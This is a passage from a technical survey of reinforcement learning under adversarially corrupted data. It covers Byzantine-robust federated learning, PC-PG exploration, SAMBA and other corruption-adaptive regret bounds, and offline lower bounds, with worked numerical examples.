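1. Take each agent's average and the number of observations behind it.
2. Reduce the 2αm largest of these numbers to the next largest, so that no agent gains too much influence by claiming a huge amount of data.
3. Draw a confidence interval around each average, which is narrower when the number of observations is larger.
4. Find the largest group of agents whose intervals all share a common point.
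5. Return the group's average, weighted by the adjusted numbers.

Suppose ten agents each report the average of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1, and two of the agents are dishonest. For a failure probability of 10%, each interval extends 0.33 to either side of the reported average. A false average can join the group only if it lies within 0.65 of every other average there. If all ten agents are in the group, the two dishonest agents can therefore move the result by at most about 0.13. With 10,000 observations per agent, the intervals are ten times narrower and this limit falls to about 0.013.

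More data therefore reduce the damage, but they would not if the adversary could corrupt a fixed share of all episodes. If it could falsify 20% of every agent's observations, all ten averages would be wrong by the same amount and their intervals would still overlap. Knowing the source of each observation helps because the dishonest agents have to disagree with honest ones, whose averages become more precise as the data grow.

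One honest agent with a vast amount of data cannot solve the problem alone, because the server cannot distinguish it from a dishonest agent that claims to have as much. Chen and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable, so a solution depends on how evenly the data are spread among the honest agents.

For online learning, they use Weighted-Clique to estimate action values in a tabular environment and add a bonus for actions that the agents have rarely tried. The honest agents all follow the same policy, which keeps their amounts of data similar. The total regret of the honest agents over K episodes each is at most of the order

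(1 + α√m) × H²S√(AmK),

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 agents and α = 10%, the first factor is 2, so the bound is only twice as large as without dishonest agents. The average gap shrinks as 1/√K.

For fixed datasets, the error of a second algorithm also vanishes as the honest agents supply more data, but only if more than 2αm agents have data on each state and action that a good policy visits.

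These methods are not level-agnostic, because the server must be given α, which can be at most about one third. They are also tabular. Chen and colleagues mention a policy gradient method for settings with dishonest agents (Fan and colleagues, 2021), but it is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. On the long chain with a distant reward, a policy that has learned nothing is already at such a point.

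The share α is also a fraction of agents, not of people. If a chatbot company treats each account as an agent, a hostile user who opens enough accounts can push α above one third without corrupting any conversations on other users' accounts.

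## Exploring while the data are corrupted

Without a good starting distribution ν, a learner must explore to find the states that a good policy visits. It must judge which states it has already covered from its own data, which an adversary can falsify. False records of visits to a state can make the learner stop searching before it reaches that state.

### How PC-PG builds its own starting distribution

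Agarwal, Henaff, Kakade and Sun proposed *PC-PG* (Policy Cover-Policy Gradient) as a solution for clean data. A policy cover is a growing collection of past policies, and the states they visit together replace ν. The learner can return to those states by rerunning the past policies, so it doesn't need a simulator that can jump to a chosen state.

The first policy, π₀, acts at random. Each round then has four steps.

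1. Run the latest policy from the ordinary starting state, stop each run with probability 1 − γ after every step, and record the state-action pair where it stops. Average φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ over K such pairs. Add up these averages for all policies so far, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, to get the coverage matrix Σ_cov.
2. Give a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) to every pair for which φᵀΣ_cov⁻¹φ is at least a threshold β. This number is large when the past policies have produced little data in the direction of φ.
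3. Run NPG on the sum of rewards and bonuses. To start an episode, draw a past policy at random, run it until it stops by chance, and continue from there with the policy that NPG is improving.
4. Add the new policy to the cover.

NPG changes the policy only in states where no action has a bonus. In other states, the policy picks at random among the actions that have one. The regression leaves out the bonus for the current state-action pair, which the learner can calculate exactly. In a linear Markov decision process, the rest of the action value is linear in the features even though the bonus jumps between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The weaker linear-Q assumption does not guarantee this linearity, because it concerns only the true rewards.

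### One round on the short chain

Take the chain of eight states again, with γ = 0.9, one-hot features and every episode starting in state 0. With one-hot features, a pair's entry in Σ_cov is λ plus the sum, over all past policies, of the share of time each spends on that pair. Let λ be 0.01 and β be 10, so that a pair has a bonus until its entry exceeds 0.1. (These settings keep the example short. The proof uses much more cautious ones.)

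The coin-flipping policy π₀ spends 11.1% of its discounted time in state 2, half of it on each action. The entry for each state-action pair in that state is 0.056 + 0.01, or about 0.066, so both pairs get a bonus of 10. All pairs further along the chain also get this bonus, while those in states 0 and 1 get none.

NPG now estimates the value of each action with the bonuses included. Under π₀, stepping forward from state 1 has a value of about 31 and going back about 18. In state 0, the values are about 22 and 18. The updates therefore make stepping forward more likely in both states, although the learner may never have seen the true reward in state 7. After enough updates, the new policy π₁ walks to state 2 and chooses between the two actions with equal probability from there on.

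| State | Share of π₀'s time | Bonus in the first round | Share of π₁'s time | Bonus in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | no | 29.6% | no |
| 1 | 24.8% | no | 26.7% | no |
| 2 | 11.1% | yes | 24.0% | no |
| 3 | 5.0% | yes | 10.8% | yes |
| 4 to 7 | 4.1% | yes | 8.8% | yes |

State 2 has now lost its bonus, so the next policy goes to state 3. With exact estimates, the learner advances one state per round. The policy π₆ spends about 14% of its time in state 7, compared with 0.4% for π₀. No pair has a bonus after that, and in the next round the learner optimises only the true reward.

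The search has to end because the bonuses run out. In a tabular problem, a state-action pair keeps its bonus only until past policies have spent enough time on it. A new policy either visits pairs with bonuses, which uses up some of those bonuses, or visits few such pairs. If it visits few even though NPG has optimised it to collect bonuses, it is already close to the best policy in the true environment. For d general features, the proof limits the total time spent on pairs with bonuses to about 2d log(N+1)/β over N rounds.

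To reach a target gap α, the proof sets λ = 1, β = α²(1 − γ)²/(4W²) and

N = 4W²d log(N+1)/(α³(1 − γ)³).

For W = 10, γ = 0.9, two features and α = 1, this gives about 13 million rounds, each with its own run of NPG. Halving α requires about eight times as many.

A neural-network version needs far fewer. *PC-PG* tested one with uncorrupted data on a problem with two combination locks, where 9 of the 10 actions at each step lead to a dead end. Each correct step gives a small negative reward, and reaching the ends of the two locks gives rewards of 5 and 2. PPO succeeded only with locks of length 2. PPO with a standard exploration bonus succeeded in 40% to 75% of runs, because it often reached the end of one lock and then failed to explore the other. The version with a policy cover succeeded in all 20 runs at each of four lengths from 2 to 15.

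### False coverage

Zhang and colleagues adapt the algorithm to corrupted data by estimating the whole mixture's coverage from new data in every round and multiplying the result by the number of policies. The original algorithm estimates each policy's coverage once and reuses that estimate, so an adversary could corrupt one early round completely and distort every later one. With new estimates, false coverage data affect only the round in which the learner collects them.

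The features have length at most 1, so each data point adds between 0 and 1 to the measured coverage of any direction. An adversary that corrupts a share ε(n) of the data in round n can therefore change the average coverage by at most ε(n), though the published proof uses the looser bound 2ε(n). The coverage estimate needs no filter, even if false rewards are unbounded.

However, the multiplication makes the error grow with the number of rounds. In the example, an unvisited pair loses its bonus once its measured total exceeds 0.09. With nine policies in the cover, 1% of false data is just enough to reach that total. The same 1% adds 1.0 when the cover has 100 policies, which is as much as a policy that always visited the pair would add, and could remove the bonuses of 11 unvisited pairs.

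Once an unvisited pair has lost its bonus, the learner has no incentive to visit it. All the learner's data on that pair are also false, so the adversary can choose the fitted value. On the short chain, the learner finishes exploring with seven policies, before an adversary who falsifies 1% of the data can hide an unvisited pair. On the chain with 20 links, the learner would be less than halfway through exploring when that became possible.

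The adversary can also replace genuine data from well-covered states, making those states seem unexplored. The learner then gives them exploration bonuses again and wastes rounds revisiting them.

### Theorem 6.1 and its three losses

Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order d²ε^(1/7) when corruption is bounded and ε is known. They get this bound by adding up three kinds of loss.

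The target α accounts for the loss that remains even with clean data, because the learner stops after finitely many rounds and updates. It adds 4α to the bound.

Corrupted regression contributes a second term. Let u be the fitted vector minus the true one, and let e be the mean squared regression error over the data from the mixture. For any pair without a bonus,

(u·φ)² ≤ (φᵀΣ_cov⁻¹φ)(uᵀΣ_cov u) ≤ β(Ne + 4λW²).

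So the learner does not need a small κ, because βN now limits how much larger the error can be at the states that matter. With the proof's settings, βN is d log(N+1)/(α(1 − γ)), or about 330 in the example with 13 million rounds. Bounded corruption makes e of order ε, as in the analysis of plain NPG, so the loss is of order √(dε/α).

(False states can also carry the learner's own bonuses, which are ten times the largest reward at γ = 0.9. The published proof uses the old limit on false returns and does not count these bonuses. Including them changes the constants but not the power of ε.)

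The third loss comes from rounds in which the learner misjudges its coverage. The proof can rely on the coverage estimate only if its error is at most 1/(2N). Half of that allowance covers sampling error, so the corrupted share ε(n) can be at most 1/(8N). With 13 million rounds, this is about one false episode in 100 million. Since the shares average at most ε over the N rounds, at most 8N²ε rounds can exceed this limit. N is of order d/α³, so the learner misjudges its coverage in at most order d²ε/α⁶ rounds.

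Leaving out constants, W, γ and logarithms, the full bound is

α + √(dε/α) + d²ε/α⁶.

Zhang and colleagues set α = ε^(1/7). The last term is then d²ε^(1/7), and the regression term is only √d × ε^(3/7).

Their pseudocode uses the SEVER filter for regression, but the proof uses the bound for ordinary regression with bounded corruption. A rough calculation, not a published result, suggests that the filter would keep the ε^(1/7) rate under unbounded corruption. The regression error would be of order √ε instead of ε, but it would add only a term of order ε^(5/28) to the gap, which is smaller than ε^(1/7).

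### Why the learner has to know ε

For plain NPG, a smaller target α requires more data but never weakens the guarantee. With exploration, a smaller α also requires more rounds, and each round tolerates less corruption. If α goes to 0 while ε stays fixed, the term in ε/α⁶ grows without limit, so the learner needs to know ε to decide how small to make α.

Suppose the true ε is 1% and the learner sets α to the seventh root of its guess. The table leaves out constants and the factors of d.

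| Guess | Target α | Coverage term ε/α⁶ | Episodes for regression, relative to the correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 3.73 | 37 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A guess ten times too low multiplies the coverage term by 7.2 and requires 37 times as many episodes, so the learner gets a weaker guarantee from more data. A guess ten times too high raises α by only 39% and divides the coverage term by 7.2. The regression term hardly matters in either case because it varies only between 0.12 and 0.16.

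A learner that doesn't know ε should therefore guess high. It then loses accuracy if the data turn out to be clean, because the guarantee cannot fall below 4α. For a guess of 10% and γ = 0.9, 4α is 2.9, while the largest possible return is 10.

These figures describe the bound, not the algorithm's performance. Nobody has shown that a low guess does this much harm in an actual environment. Zhang and colleagues' experiments tested FPG-TRPO but not their version of PC-PG.

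### How many features the guarantee allows

Zhang and colleagues say that the bound becomes vacuous when d reaches the order of ε^(−2/3), but this exponent is wrong. Setting d²ε^(1/7) equal to 1 gives d = ε^(−1/14). At ε = 0.01, the limit is therefore 1.4 features, not the roughly 21 given by the printed formula, and two features give a bound of 2.07. With ten features, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁴.

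The comparison with 1 also assumes that the hidden constant is 1. In the published proof, the constant in front of ε^(1/7) is above 10¹⁸ when W = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and there are two features. Like the bound for plain NPG, this bound gives no usable number for a real system.

Part of the weakness comes from the proof's choice of α = ε^(1/7), which ignores d even though the learner knows it. With α = (d²ε)^(1/7), the same three terms sum to order d^(2/7)ε^(1/7). With all constants set to 1 and ε = 0.01, this sum reaches 1 at ten features.

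The proof also seems to overstate the effect of misjudged rounds. It adds 2H/(1 − γ) for each one, where H is the length of the longest run, so a single misjudged round pushes the bound above the largest possible return. But the learner finishes by picking one of its N policies at random, and the other terms in the bound are averages over the N rounds, so each misjudged round should add only 1/N as much. Dividing by N turns the last term into dε/α³, and the best choice of α then gives a gap of order (dε)^(1/4). This correction is not a published theorem, and the constant is still around 10¹².

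Some dependence on d may be hard to avoid with this strategy. The algorithm tries to collect data in every feature direction it can reach, but even when it succeeds, this uniform coverage only guarantees a κ of order d. Zhang and colleagues expect that a method without this dependence would have to move its data gradually towards the states the best policy visits. They leave designing such a method as an open problem.

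### Mixing in a random policy

A simpler way to keep some coverage is to make every policy act at random some of the time. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) does this in environments that react to the learner's policy. For example, a recommender system changes what its users like, which changes the rewards for later recommendations.

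Their learner deploys a policy, collects a batch of data, computes a new policy and repeats. To compute the new policy, it first produces a table of how often that policy should visit each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Before deployment, it adds a constant c to every entry and sets the probability of each action in a state in proportion to the resulting value. If two actions in a state have entries 5 and 0 and c is 0.1, their probabilities become 98% and 2%. If both entries are 0, each action has a probability of 50%.

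Pollatos and colleagues assume that this is enough for every deployed policy to make at least B(c) > 0 discounted visits to every pair per episode. A share ε of the data points may have false next states and false rewards of any size. The learner needs to estimate two gradients. For each entry of one, it finds the median of the data and averages the share 1 − ε of the data closest to that median, so it needs ε as an input. Ordinary averaging is enough for the other gradient, which does not involve rewards.

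The final policy's error includes a term of order √ε. This term shrinks faster than ε^(1/7) as ε falls, but the two results measure different things. Pollatos and colleagues bound the distance between the table of visits for the learned policy and the one for a *performatively stable* policy, which is the best response to the environment it creates. A different policy might create a better environment and earn more, so being close to a stable policy does not guarantee a small optimality gap.

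Their adversary is also weaker in a way that matters for exploration. In the main analysis it cannot alter the recorded states and actions, only what follows them, so it cannot make an unvisited pair look covered. (They say that a more complicated analysis could drop this restriction.)

The rate of √ε also holds only for a fixed c. The bound contains a term 4c√(SA), which does not shrink with ε. With 64 states, 4 actions and c = 0.01, this term is 0.64. A smaller c reduces it but also lowers B(c), which increases the corruption term because that term grows like √(ε/B(c)). If B(c) is proportional to c, the sum of the two terms is smallest when c is of order ε^(1/3), and the error is then also of order ε^(1/3). This rough calculation leaves out other parts of the bound that do not depend on ε.

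On the long chain, B(c) is tiny for every c because the learner may deploy the coin-flipping policy, which makes only about 6 × 10⁻⁷ discounted visits per episode to each pair in state 20. At ε = 0.01, the ratio ε/B(c) is therefore at least 17,000. Random actions preserve coverage where the environment is easy to explore, but they do not steer the learner towards a distant state as bonuses do.

Pollatos and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid of 64 cells, where the rewards depended on how often the current policy visited each cell. They added noise with mean Z to the rewards of corrupted data points and sometimes changed the next state. With 1% corruption, ordinary averaging made successive policies fluctuate more as Z increased, while the robust estimator was almost unaffected. At a fixed Z, both methods became less stable as ε increased. The plots show how much the policy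 changed between rounds, which supports the claim about stability. They don't show how much reward it earned, and a learner can settle on a bad policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance.

### Exploring without knowing the level

Two later methods work without a known corruption level, but neither is a version of PC-PG for an unknown ε. SAMBA, the policy gradient algorithm that Liu and colleagues analyse, is for bandits, where the learner has to try out its actions but never has to reach a distant state.

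*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) deals with full decision processes. It starts from an algorithm that takes a guess at the amount of transition corruption as input. One layer makes this algorithm stable enough to combine with others, and a second layer uses the stable algorithm to build one that works when the amount is unknown. The construction does not depend on policy gradients.

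A similar idea might remove the need to know ε in Theorem 6.1, though this argument is a sketch, not a published result. Suppose all rewards, clean and false, lie between 0 and 1. The learner trains ten copies of robust PC-PG with guesses for ε of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 51.2%. It gives each copy as many episodes as the lowest guess requires, tests each final policy on an equal number of new episodes, and keeps the policy with the highest average return.

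An adversary can also corrupt the tests, but because rewards are bounded, falsifying a share x of the episodes in one test can shift the average return by at most about xH. Concentrating the corruption in one block is a more serious problem. The data are split into 20 equal blocks, ten for training and ten for tests, so a total corruption level of 1% can become 20% of any one block. The copy with a guess of 25.6% covers this case, but its target α is 0.82 instead of 0.52.

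For small ε, the loss from the tests is of order ε and the loss from training remains of order ε^(1/7), ignoring logarithms and factors of d. The lowest guess still limits the accuracy when the data are clean. The learner would therefore have to choose the smallest corruption level to prepare for, and the amount of data it needs would depend on that choice instead of on ε.

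## Regret that adapts to an unknown amount of corruption

The robust version of PC-PG needs ε because it must decide in advance how much to explore. Several other methods avoid that decision and do not take C as an input. Their regret bounds add a term that grows with C to the regret on clean data, so the bounds are weaker only if corruption occurs. All of these methods assume that the adversary chooses its corruption before it sees the learner's action.

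### SAMBA and the cost of one false reward

SAMBA, the policy gradient method for bandits, keeps a probability for each of K actions, all equal at first, and treats the action with the highest probability as the leader. In each round it draws an action, receives a reward R of 0 or 1, and updates the probabilities with a step size η:

- If it drew the leader, every other action a loses η p_a² R/p_leader.
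- If it drew another action a, that action gains η p_a R.
- The leader's new probability is whatever remains.

A reward of 0 changes nothing. Suppose the leader has probability 0.9, its only rival has 0.1, and η is 0.05. A success of the leader lowers the rival's probability by 0.0006, and a success of the rival raises it by 0.005, nine times as much. Since the learner draws the leader nine times as often, the two effects cancel on average if both actions succeed equally often. In general, the expected change in a rival's probability p_a is η p_a²(r_a − r_leader), where r is an action's average reward, so every rival's probability falls on average once the best action leads.

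Walton and Denisov proved in 2023 that the regret of SAMBA on clean data is of order K log T/Δ, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the best action's lead over the second best. Liu and colleagues kept the algorithm as it was and proved that with corruption the regret is of order

K log T/Δ + C/Δ.

The second term reflects how long SAMBA takes to recover. Suppose there are two actions, the better one leads, and the adversary corrupts one round by c. It can lower the leader's average reward by c and raise the rival's by c, so the rival's probability p rises by at most ηp²(2c − Δ) in expectation. Each later clean round lowers p by at least ηΔp² as long as p stays above its old level, so roughly 2c/Δ clean rounds undo the damage. The false reward has no effect after that because SAMBA stores only its current probabilities, whereas a learner that averages all past rewards would keep it in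 the average forever.

(Liu and colleagues' sketch of the proof gives 4c/Δ for any number of actions. One step of it works only if the rivals are about equally likely, so with many actions the constant could be larger.)

With two actions, the regret per round is at most Δ, so 2C/Δ rounds of recovery add at most 2C. With more actions, the regret in some rounds is much larger than Δ, which is why the general bound contains C/Δ. Liu and colleagues often write this term as C, which is accurate only if Δ is treated as a constant. When Δ = 0.05, C/Δ is 20 times as large as C.

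Earlier bandit methods either had a worse clean term or needed much more computation. BARBAR, which Gupta, Koren and Talwar proposed in 2019, divides the run into about log T phases and tries every action about log T times in each phase to detect corruption. Its regret therefore grows with log² T even when the data are clean. Other methods achieve C + K log T/Δ, which is better than SAMBA's bound when Δ is small, but most of them solve an optimisation problem in every round. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, one of these methods took 1,733 seconds per run, compared with 2.3 seconds for SAMBA.

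The simulations had 100,000 rounds and corruption budgets C of up to 5,000, which the adversary used at the start, in the middle or at random times. SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, though its advantage shrank as C grew. With six actions and C = 3,000, its average regret was 630, compared with 1,474 for the next best method, which takes C as an input. A regret so far below C suggests that the attack was inefficient. It followed a fixed schedule that did not depend on the learner's current probabilities, so the simulations provide little evidence about the worst case.

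### Layers and competing guesses

In a decision process, a false reward or transition can also mislead the learner about states many steps earlier. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues arrange their parallel learners in layers that act at different rates, an idea from an earlier bandit algorithm. In the simplest version, layer 1 acts in half the rounds, layer 2 in a quarter, layer 3 in an eighth, and so on. When a layer rules out an action, the layers that act more often must drop it too.

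Suppose the adversary corrupts 128 rounds. Layer 7 acts with probability 1/128, and the adversary commits before the learner draws a layer, so layer 7 receives about one false reward on average, which it can easily tolerate. But it also receives only 1/128 of the clean data, so it needs 128 times as long to identify a bad action. Meanwhile, the faster layers may keep choosing that action. This delay is why C multiplies the clean regret in the bandit algorithm's bound. The C√T bound for tabular decision processes has the same weakness.

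Chen, Du and Jamieson were the first to make corruption an added term in reinforcement learning. Wei, Dann and Zimmert then obtained the best possible dependence on C and T for tabular problems, without knowing C. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem, their regret is at most of order

min(1/Δ, √T) + C,

where Δ is now the difference in value between the best and the second-best policy.

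The method tests guesses at C, the total corruption, against each other. In a simplified example, a learner with a guess of 8 has earned an average reward of 0.60 over 5,000 episodes. Its regret formula, say √t + 8 after t episodes, allows a total regret of about 79, or 0.016 per episode. If the guess is right, false rewards can have changed the average by at most another 0.002, so no policy should earn much more than 0.62 per episode. But a learner with a guess of 128 has averaged 0.70 over 2,000 episodes, and a total corruption of 8 could have inflated that average by only 0.004. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, so the guess of 8 must be too low, and the method discards that learner.

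If a learner with a low guess never fails such a test, it earns nearly as much reward as one whose guess is high enough, so keeping it does little harm even if its guess is wrong.

For linear Markov decision processes, Wei and colleagues give two algorithms. One is computationally efficient and has regret of order √((1 + C)T). The other has regret of order √T + C but is not computationally efficient. The table shows the three forms of regret bound at a corruption level of 1%, counting one unit of C per corrupted episode and setting all constants and the largest possible gap to 1.

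| Regret bound | Average gap after 10,000 episodes | After 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| C√T | 1.0 | 10 |
| √((1 + C)T) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| √T + C | 0.020 | 0.011 |

A regret bound of C√T again gives no useful guarantee. With a bound of √((1 + C)T), the average gap approaches √ε as the data grow. This matches the power of ε in the guarantee for plain NPG with bounded corruption, but the method here needs no ready-made starting distribution.

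### Policy optimisation and the term √(UC)

Neither of these methods improves a policy by gradient steps. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) analyses a method that is closer to NPG. It works on tabular problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1, which the learner tries to keep low.

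The adversary can change the losses but not the transitions, which are fixed and unknown. It can respond to earlier episodes, but it chooses the losses before the learner acts. For each step of an episode, C includes the largest change to any loss at that step, even if the learner never visits the state where it occurs.

In every state, the method chooses action probabilities that minimise the sum of past estimated losses plus a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches 0. NPG's exponential update follows from the same rule with a different penalty. Because the transitions are unknown, the method evaluates actions under the most favourable transition probabilities that its data allow. It also subtracts an exploration bonus from the estimated losses. An action's bonus includes bonuses from later in the episode, just as its value includes later rewards. This draws the learner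 towards states where its estimates are poor, much as the bonuses in PC-PG do.

If the best policy is unique, the regret is at most of order U + √(UC), plus smaller terms. U is the clean-data part and depends on the feedback:

- With full information, the learner sees the whole table of losses after each episode, and U = H²S²A log²T/Δ_min.
- With bandit feedback, it sees only the losses along its own path, and U = H²S⁴A log²T/Δ_min.

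Δ_min is the smallest increase in expected total loss from taking a wrong action in any state and then following the best policy.

The term √(UC) comes from a self-bounding argument, in which the regret appears on both sides of an inequality. Li and colleagues only sketch this argument. Let R be the regret measured with the losses the learner observes, including false ones, and let x be the regret measured with the clean average losses.

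1. Each wrong action adds at least Δ_min to x. If the learner rarely takes wrong actions, its estimates also cause little further regret. Together these facts give R ≤ √(Ux), up to constants.
2. Corruption can change the total loss of the learner by at most C, and that of the best policy by at most C. So x ≤ R + 2C.
3. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives R² ≤ UR + 2UC, and therefore R ≤ U + √(2UC).

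Li and colleagues' theorem bounds R, not x. With U = 1,000 and C = 10,000, R is at most about 5,500, which is less than C. R is a suitable measure when the changes in the losses are real, such as higher delivery costs during a strike. If the changed losses are false reports, the relevant quantity is x, the regret on clean losses. Step 2 allows x to be as large as 25,500, so its bound is of order U + C rather than U + √(UC). Liu and colleagues make the same point about earlier bandit results with a √C term.

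Even when U is too large to be useful and the adversary chooses every loss, the method guarantees that R grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. Adding 2C again gives a regret bound for the clean losses of order C plus the smaller of U and a multiple of √T. This resembles Wei and colleagues' tabular result, but theirs also covers corrupted transitions and does not come from policy optimisation. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* covers both kinds of corruption with a bound of U + √(UC_L) + C_P, where C_L measures the corruption of losses and C_P that of transitions.

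With full information and arbitrary losses, Li and colleagues' leading term in the worst case is √(H²S²AT). *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) reduces it to √(H³SAT), which is smaller by a factor of √(S/H). This result assumes that the adversary fixes all its rewards in advance, so it does not cover an adversary that reacts to the learner.

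None of these bounds is informative for a modest amount of data. In a problem with 50 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and Δ_min = 0.1, Li and colleagues' bound for clean data falls below the largest possible regret only after about 850 million episodes, assuming full information and setting all constants to 1. Bandit feedback multiplies U by another 2,500.

### Waiting for a rare action

A learner with bandit feedback observes only the reward of the action it chose. A common way to estimate the rewards of all the actions is to divide the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action, and to record 0 for the others. If an action has probability p and reward r, its estimate is r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the estimate's expected value is r.

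Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain how a strong adversary exploits this. If an adversary commits to a change c before the learner draws an action that has probability p, the estimate shifts by c/p with probability p, which averages to c. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the rare action and use its budget only then, so each unit shifts the estimate by 1/p. For an action with probability 1%, this is 100 times the average effect of a unit committed before the draw.

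SAMBA has the same weakness, as an unpublished example shows. The example has two actions, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and a step size of 0.05. Whenever SAMBA draws the good action and it succeeds, a strong adversary reports a failure. The good action's probability therefore never rises, and it falls each time the bad action succeeds. After a million rounds, it is about 1 in 10,000.

The adversary has falsified only about 680 rewards, because the learner rarely tried the good action, yet the regret is about 600,000. An adversary that had to commit before each draw would need to lower the good action's average reward by 0.8 in every round to have the same effect, for a total corruption of 800,000. Liu and colleagues' theorem allows large regret with that much corruption, so the example does not contradict it.

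### Limiting the effect of each observation

Uncertainty weighting prevents this amplification if the average reward is a fixed linear function of d features. He et al. (2022) introduced it for bandits. The learner fits the rewards by a regression that gives less weight to observations of unfamiliar actions. The uncertainty of an action with features x is √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the identity matrix plus the weighted sum of xxᵀ over past observations. This is essentially the quantity PC-PG uses to award its bonuses. An observation gets a weight of 1 if its action's uncertainty is at most λ, and otherwise λ divided by that uncertainty.

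A reward corrupted by c can then move the estimate for any action by at most cλ times that action's uncertainty. Corruption totalling C can move it by at most Cλ times that uncertainty. With λ = √d/C, this limit is √d times the uncertainty, which is about the margin the learner already needs for ordinary noise.

Suppose there are four actions with one-hot features and C is 20, so λ is 0.1. The first observation of an action has an uncertainty of 1 and gets a weight of 0.1. If the adversary reports 1 instead of 0, the estimate rises by 0.09, compared with 0.5 without weighting. But weighting also slows learning about a new action, because raising that action's entry in Σ from 1 to 100 takes about 180 observations instead of 99.

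The regret is of order d√T + dC against a strong adversary. Ye and colleagues use similar weights when they fit a model of the transitions in a decision process.

The factor d in the corruption term is unavoidable because, as in Ye and colleagues' lower bound, the adversary can hide one good action among d. But the term can be as low as √d × C if the adversary must commit before the learner acts, where C counts the largest change to any action.

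Weighted regression no longer works if the true rewards change from round to round, because there is no single function to fit. Di and Gu study this problem. They improve the best earlier regret bound, of order √(d³T) + dC, to √(dT log K) + dC for K actions and to d√T + dC for general sets of actions.

The algorithm gives each action a number called its radius, which never decreases. It estimates rewards so that a false reward moves an action's estimate by at most three times that action's radius, whichever action the learner drew. Corruption can therefore lower a good action's total estimated reward by at most 3C times its radius. The algorithm adds a bonus that includes exactly this amount, so corruption alone cannot make the good action fall behind. The bonuses on other actions add to the regret, but a bound on how fast the radii can grow keeps this addition to the order of dC.

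For general action sets, the algorithm needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so it is impractical. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

### Why a strong adversary defeats level-agnostic regret bounds

The weights used by He and colleagues and the bonuses used by Di and Gu both contain C, so the user has to supply it. No algorithm can guarantee regret of order √T + C against a strong adversary without knowing C, by a standard argument with two environments.

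Suppose a learner has a regret of at most 1,000 over a million clean rounds. In environment A, action 1 always gives a reward of 0.50 and action 2 always gives 0.25, so the learner can try action 2 only about 4,000 times on average. Environment B is the same except that action 2 gives 0.75, but the adversary reports 0.25 whenever the learner tries action 2. Each false report adds 0.5 to the total corruption, so 4,000 of them add 2,000.

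The learner sees the same data in both environments, so it behaves the same way. In B it therefore chooses action 1 in about 996,000 rounds and loses 0.25 each time, for a regret of about 249,000. Ignoring constants, a bound of √T + C would allow only 3,000.

A learner that does better on clean data can be deceived with less corruption, because it abandons poor actions sooner and leaves the adversary fewer rewards to falsify. If its regret on clean data is of order log T, as SAMBA's is, a corruption budget of order log T is enough to deceive it. Knowing C helps because the learner can keep trying action 2 until the adversary would have used up its budget.

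A user who does not know C can give the algorithm √T instead. If the regret bound is d√T + dC, this adds no more than the clean term d√T. The guarantee then holds for any true C up to √T, which is 1,000 in a million rounds, but not for larger C. The argument above shows that little improvement is possible when d is small, because a corruption budget of about twice the clean regret can already make regret proportional to T.

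### Regret in C and the final policy's gap in ε

Zhang and colleagues prove that plain NPG achieves a gap of order √ε against a strong adversary without knowing ε. This does not contradict the result above, because their theorem counts only the gaps of the policies, not the regret from training episodes. Those episodes start from the distribution ν, so NPG keeps trying every action that matters, however bad it looks. If half the episodes start with action 2, an adversary has to corrupt half of all episodes to disguise that action completely. Starting so many episodes with a bad action would make the regret very large if those episodes counted towards it.

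A regret bound in terms of C gives a bound in terms of ε on the final policy's gap under three conditions. The regret must be measured on clean rewards, the learner must pick its final policy at random from those it played, and the corruption in each episode must be bounded. Li and colleagues' result meets the first condition only after the 2C correction. If a fraction ε of the episodes is corrupt, C is at most HεT, so the average gap approaches at most 2Hε as T grows, which is a fraction 2ε of the largest possible loss. The result still applies only to an adversary that commits first and does not alter the transitions.

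Turning a bound on the gap into a regret bound is harder, because a guarantee for the final policy doesn't limit the loss during training. The learner has to stop training at some point and use the result. Suppose a method guarantees a gap of at most √ε once it has enough data, on a scale where no gap exceeds 1. It trains on the first 100,000 of a million episodes and then keeps its final policy.

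If the adversary corrupts 1,000 episodes, it may put them all in the training period, where they make up 1% of the 100,000 episodes. The gap in each later episode is then at most 0.1. Regret is at most 100,000 during training and at most 90,000 over the remaining 900,000 episodes, for a total of at most 190,000. A bound of the form √T + C would give 2,000. An algorithm that does not know C can guarantee the larger bound against a strong adversary, but not the smaller one.

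## Learning from a fixed, corrupted dataset

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed dataset, with no further access to the environment. For example, a hospital that learns a treatment policy from old patient records cannot try a doubtful treatment on new patients to check an estimate. NPG, PC-PG and SAMBA can correct their estimates because they keep acting while they learn, so they record more true outcomes of any action that false data make attractive.

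Zhang and colleagues extend their corruption model to a fixed dataset of N records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An adversary sees the whole dataset and may replace up to εN records with its own, including false states and actions. Here ε limits the fraction of corrupted steps, not episodes. Each episode has H steps and the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no expected return exceeds H.

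### A lower bound that grows with the number of features

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a linear Markov decision process with d features in which an adversary can force a gap of order Hdε with a fixed positive probability by changing only the rewards. The bound holds even if the learner chooses in advance how to spread the data over states and actions, as long as it does not know the environment.

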